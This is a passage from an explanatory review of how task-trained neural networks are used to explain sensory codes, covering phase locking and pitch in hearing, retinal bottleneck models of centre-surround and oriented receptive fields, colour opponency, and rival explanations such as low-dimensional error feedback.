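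The case for timing in word recognition is the weakest of the three. It rests mainly on an experiment in which replacing the fine structure of the sound wave with steady tones in some frequency bands made speech in noise harder for people to understand. Networks with the 50 Hz limit did not show this effect. Among networks with phase locking, the effect was larger in those that had also learned to recognise voices (5.8 decibels, compared with 4.1 for words alone). People may therefore rely on timing for words partly because the same circuits also serve other tasks.

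The voice results do not distinguish a limit of 320 Hz from one of 3,000 Hz, although in the pitch study human-like judgments required a limit above 1,000 Hz. Saddler and McDermott suggest that speech experiments with finer tests of pitch might reveal a difference.

### Narrowing the optic nerve

Unlike the hearing studies, which mostly explain behaviour, a study of vision tries to explain the code itself, starting from a difference between the retina and the cortex. Many cells at the output of the retina have centre-surround receptive fields, so light at one point excites them and light around it inhibits them, or the reverse. Suppose each cell in a row subtracts the average brightness of its two neighbours from the brightness at its own position. For brightnesses of 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, the cells on either side of the step give −2 and 2, and those in the uniform stretches give 0. Most V1 cells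 instead respond to edges of a particular orientation.

Efficient coding can produce both kinds of cell, but with a different constraint for each. One account limits the number of synapses in the retina and the total firing rate in V1, and it's not clear why the two areas should be constrained differently.

In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) tried to explain the representations in both the retina and the visual cortex with one network. The network sorted small greyscale photographs into ten categories. Its first two layers modelled the retina, and the rest modelled the brain's visual areas. Every convolutional layer had 32 channels except the second, which represented the optic nerve and had between 1 and 32. To find a unit's receptive field, the team calculated how a slight change to each pixel of a blank image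 would alter the unit's activation. This is equivalent to a standard method in physiology that uses faint random noise.

Most of the second layer's receptive fields were oriented when it had 32 channels. When it had only four, two or one, its receptive fields were centre-surround, and oriented ones appeared in the third layer. The oriented units typically combined centre-surround units lined up along the edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for real cells. When two consecutive layers were narrowed to imitate the retina and its relay in the thalamus, both developed centre-surround fields and the next layer developed oriented ones. Centre-surround fields still emerged when each position had its own filter, which limits the number of cells without limiting the number of cell types.

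The network's bottleneck is much looser than the optic nerve's. A layer with one channel has as many units as the photograph has pixels, and a layer with four channels has four times as many. The human eye, by contrast, has roughly a hundred photoreceptors for every fibre of the optic nerve. The second layer was narrow only compared with its neighbours. Lindsey and colleagues consider the later expansion decisive, since the receptive fields stayed centre-surround until the number of units grew again.

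### Adding depth and colour

The retinal code also depended on the depth of the network after it. Lindsey and colleagues varied the number of convolutional layers after the bottleneck from zero to four. With more layers, the simulated retina became more linear and preserved more of the image. With fewer layers, it lost more detail but made the object categories easier to separate with a linear classifier, because less of the network remained to do the categorising.

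Differences in brain depth could explain why retinas encode images differently across species. The most common output cell in the mouse retina seems to detect predators overhead, whereas the most common one in primates responds almost linearly to light. But species also differ in their habitats, prey and other senses, as Slapik (2025) points out in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*. Slapik trained networks with two to five layers on the same photographs. The first layer was more selective for particular images in the shallowest networks than in deeper ones, and a linear decoder could identify categories from it more accurately. But adding filters to the first layer also increased selectivity, so brain depth is not the only possible explanation.

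In some animals, orientation selectivity appears in the retina, before signals reach the cortex. Vita, Orsi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*, identified three classes of orientation-selective cells in the mouse retina. This fits the idea that animals with smaller brains do more processing in the eye, but it means the sequence from centre-surround to oriented fields is not universal.

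Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, retrained the same kind of network on colour photographs. They called a unit colour-opponent if some hues raised its activation above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that level. When the narrow layer had a single channel, nearly every unit in it was colour-opponent, most often between red and green, a pairing also found in primate vision. Randomly shuffling the colour channels of the input removed colour opponency but left opponency to striped patterns. The bottleneck therefore did not produce colour opponency without the regular colours of natural images.

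The networks stop matching the brain soon after the bottleneck. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) found that most units in the next layer were not colour-opponent, whereas many orientation-tuned cells in V1 are colour-opponent. In the 2019 study, adding layers also shifted the whole pattern to later layers, so the pattern depended more on distance from the output than on distance from the input. This is awkward for a model of the retina, because a brain has no single output layer from which to measure that distance.

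The colour studies don't confirm the shift from centre-surround to oriented fields either, because their test for spatial opponency doesn't distinguish between the two. In one example network with four channels in the narrow layer, three receptive fields looked like edge filters, but Harris and colleagues considered all four too noisy to classify by eye.

### Other routes to the same code

The weakest premise of the bottleneck explanation is that nothing else would give the same code. Standard training sends an error signal backwards through the same connections that carry activity forwards, so narrowing a layer restricts both what later layers receive about the image and what earlier layers receive about their errors.

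Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, separated the effect of a narrow layer from that of a low-dimensional error signal by giving the error signal its own connections. Their method reduces the output's error values to r numbers, then expands these into one correction for each unit in a hidden layer. In their model of early vision, a small r gave centre-surround filters, while a narrow layer with a full error signal gave oriented ones. If the same holds for the networks of Lindsey and colleagues, their centre-surround fields may come from how the networks learned rather than from the need to send images through a narrow nerve.

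A different task can produce the same code. *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* describes simulated evolution of networks that had to report lightness. The best networks developed an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. A centre-surround retina is therefore poor evidence that object recognition in particular shaped the eye.

Lindsey and colleagues tested one rival explanation. An earlier model had produced centre-surround fields by adding noise to the images and penalizing activity, but in their own network without a bottleneck, the fields stayed oriented under both conditions. This result is evidence against noise and activity penalties only in networks like theirs. Real eyes also impose constraints that the bottleneck model leaves out. In *Convolutional neural networks develop major organizational principles of early visual cortex*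 (da Costa, Kornemann and colleagues, 2024), a network made to sample images as the retina does developed several organizational features of early visual cortex.

The pitch explanation is harder to replace than an explanation of a single type of filter, because an alternative would have to account for the reliance on low harmonics, the effect of loudness, the missing fundamental and the reversal with unnatural sounds.

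### Does training stand in for evolution?

Saddler and colleagues accept that no animal learns pitch from two million labelled clips, and they use training only to obtain a well-optimized system. If evolution and training both come close to the best solution, they may produce similar behaviour by different routes.

This reply depends on the networks performing nearly as well as an ideal observer. Saddler and McDermott checked this for telling two pure tones apart, a task with known ideal observers. Networks with the 50 Hz limit came close to the ideal observer that uses only average firing rates, and networks with the 3,000 Hz limit came close to the one that also uses timing. No such check exists for recognising a voice at a party. A network with poor timing might fail there because training went badly rather than because it lacked the information. Using ten network designs for each condition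 and comparing patterns of errors as well as accuracy make this less likely.

Different neural codes could produce the same behaviour, even if that behaviour were optimal. Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden layers, and Hanut and Kadmon's results suggest that the learning rule influences which filters emerge. The inference is therefore safer for behaviour, such as which voices people confuse, than for receptive fields.

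Artificial units are also simpler than neurons, so they may need a code that neurons can do without. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, gave each unit a fixed number of inputs, either from neighbouring sound frequencies or from random ones. Networks with neighbouring inputs recognised spoken digits better, and scrambling the order of the frequencies removed the advantage. The advantage also shrank as units gained more internal memory, and it disappeared at the highest settings.

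The choice of task is also open to question, because hearing has to serve many purposes at once and people did not evolve to label short clips. When Saddler and colleagues replaced the simulated cochlea with filters that the network could learn, the learned filters differed from those of the ear, and behaviour became less human-like in two of the five experiments. Training on pitch alone therefore doesn't explain the cochlea's filters. The team treats the ear as a given constraint, reasoning that many other tasks probably shaped it.

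### What retraining adds to a similarity score

Two networks with different similarity scores often differ in architecture, training data and task, so it's hard to know which difference matters. The networks with 1,000 Hz and 3,000 Hz ears had the same designs, sounds and tasks, so if one group behaves more like people, the change to the ear is responsible. A flaw in the measure that affects both groups equally, such as scoring every network too high, cannot explain the difference between them.

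Retraining can therefore support a causal claim about networks, which a single similarity score cannot. Applying the claim to animals still depends on the three premises, but it also yields predictions that could show one of them to be false. Owls, for example, use phase locking well above 1,000 Hz to locate sounds, perhaps because their small heads produce shorter delays between the ears. Saddler and McDermott propose training networks with an owl's head and the sounds an owl needs to locate. If those networks also stopped improving at 1,000 Hz, that would be evidence against their explanation of the human limit.
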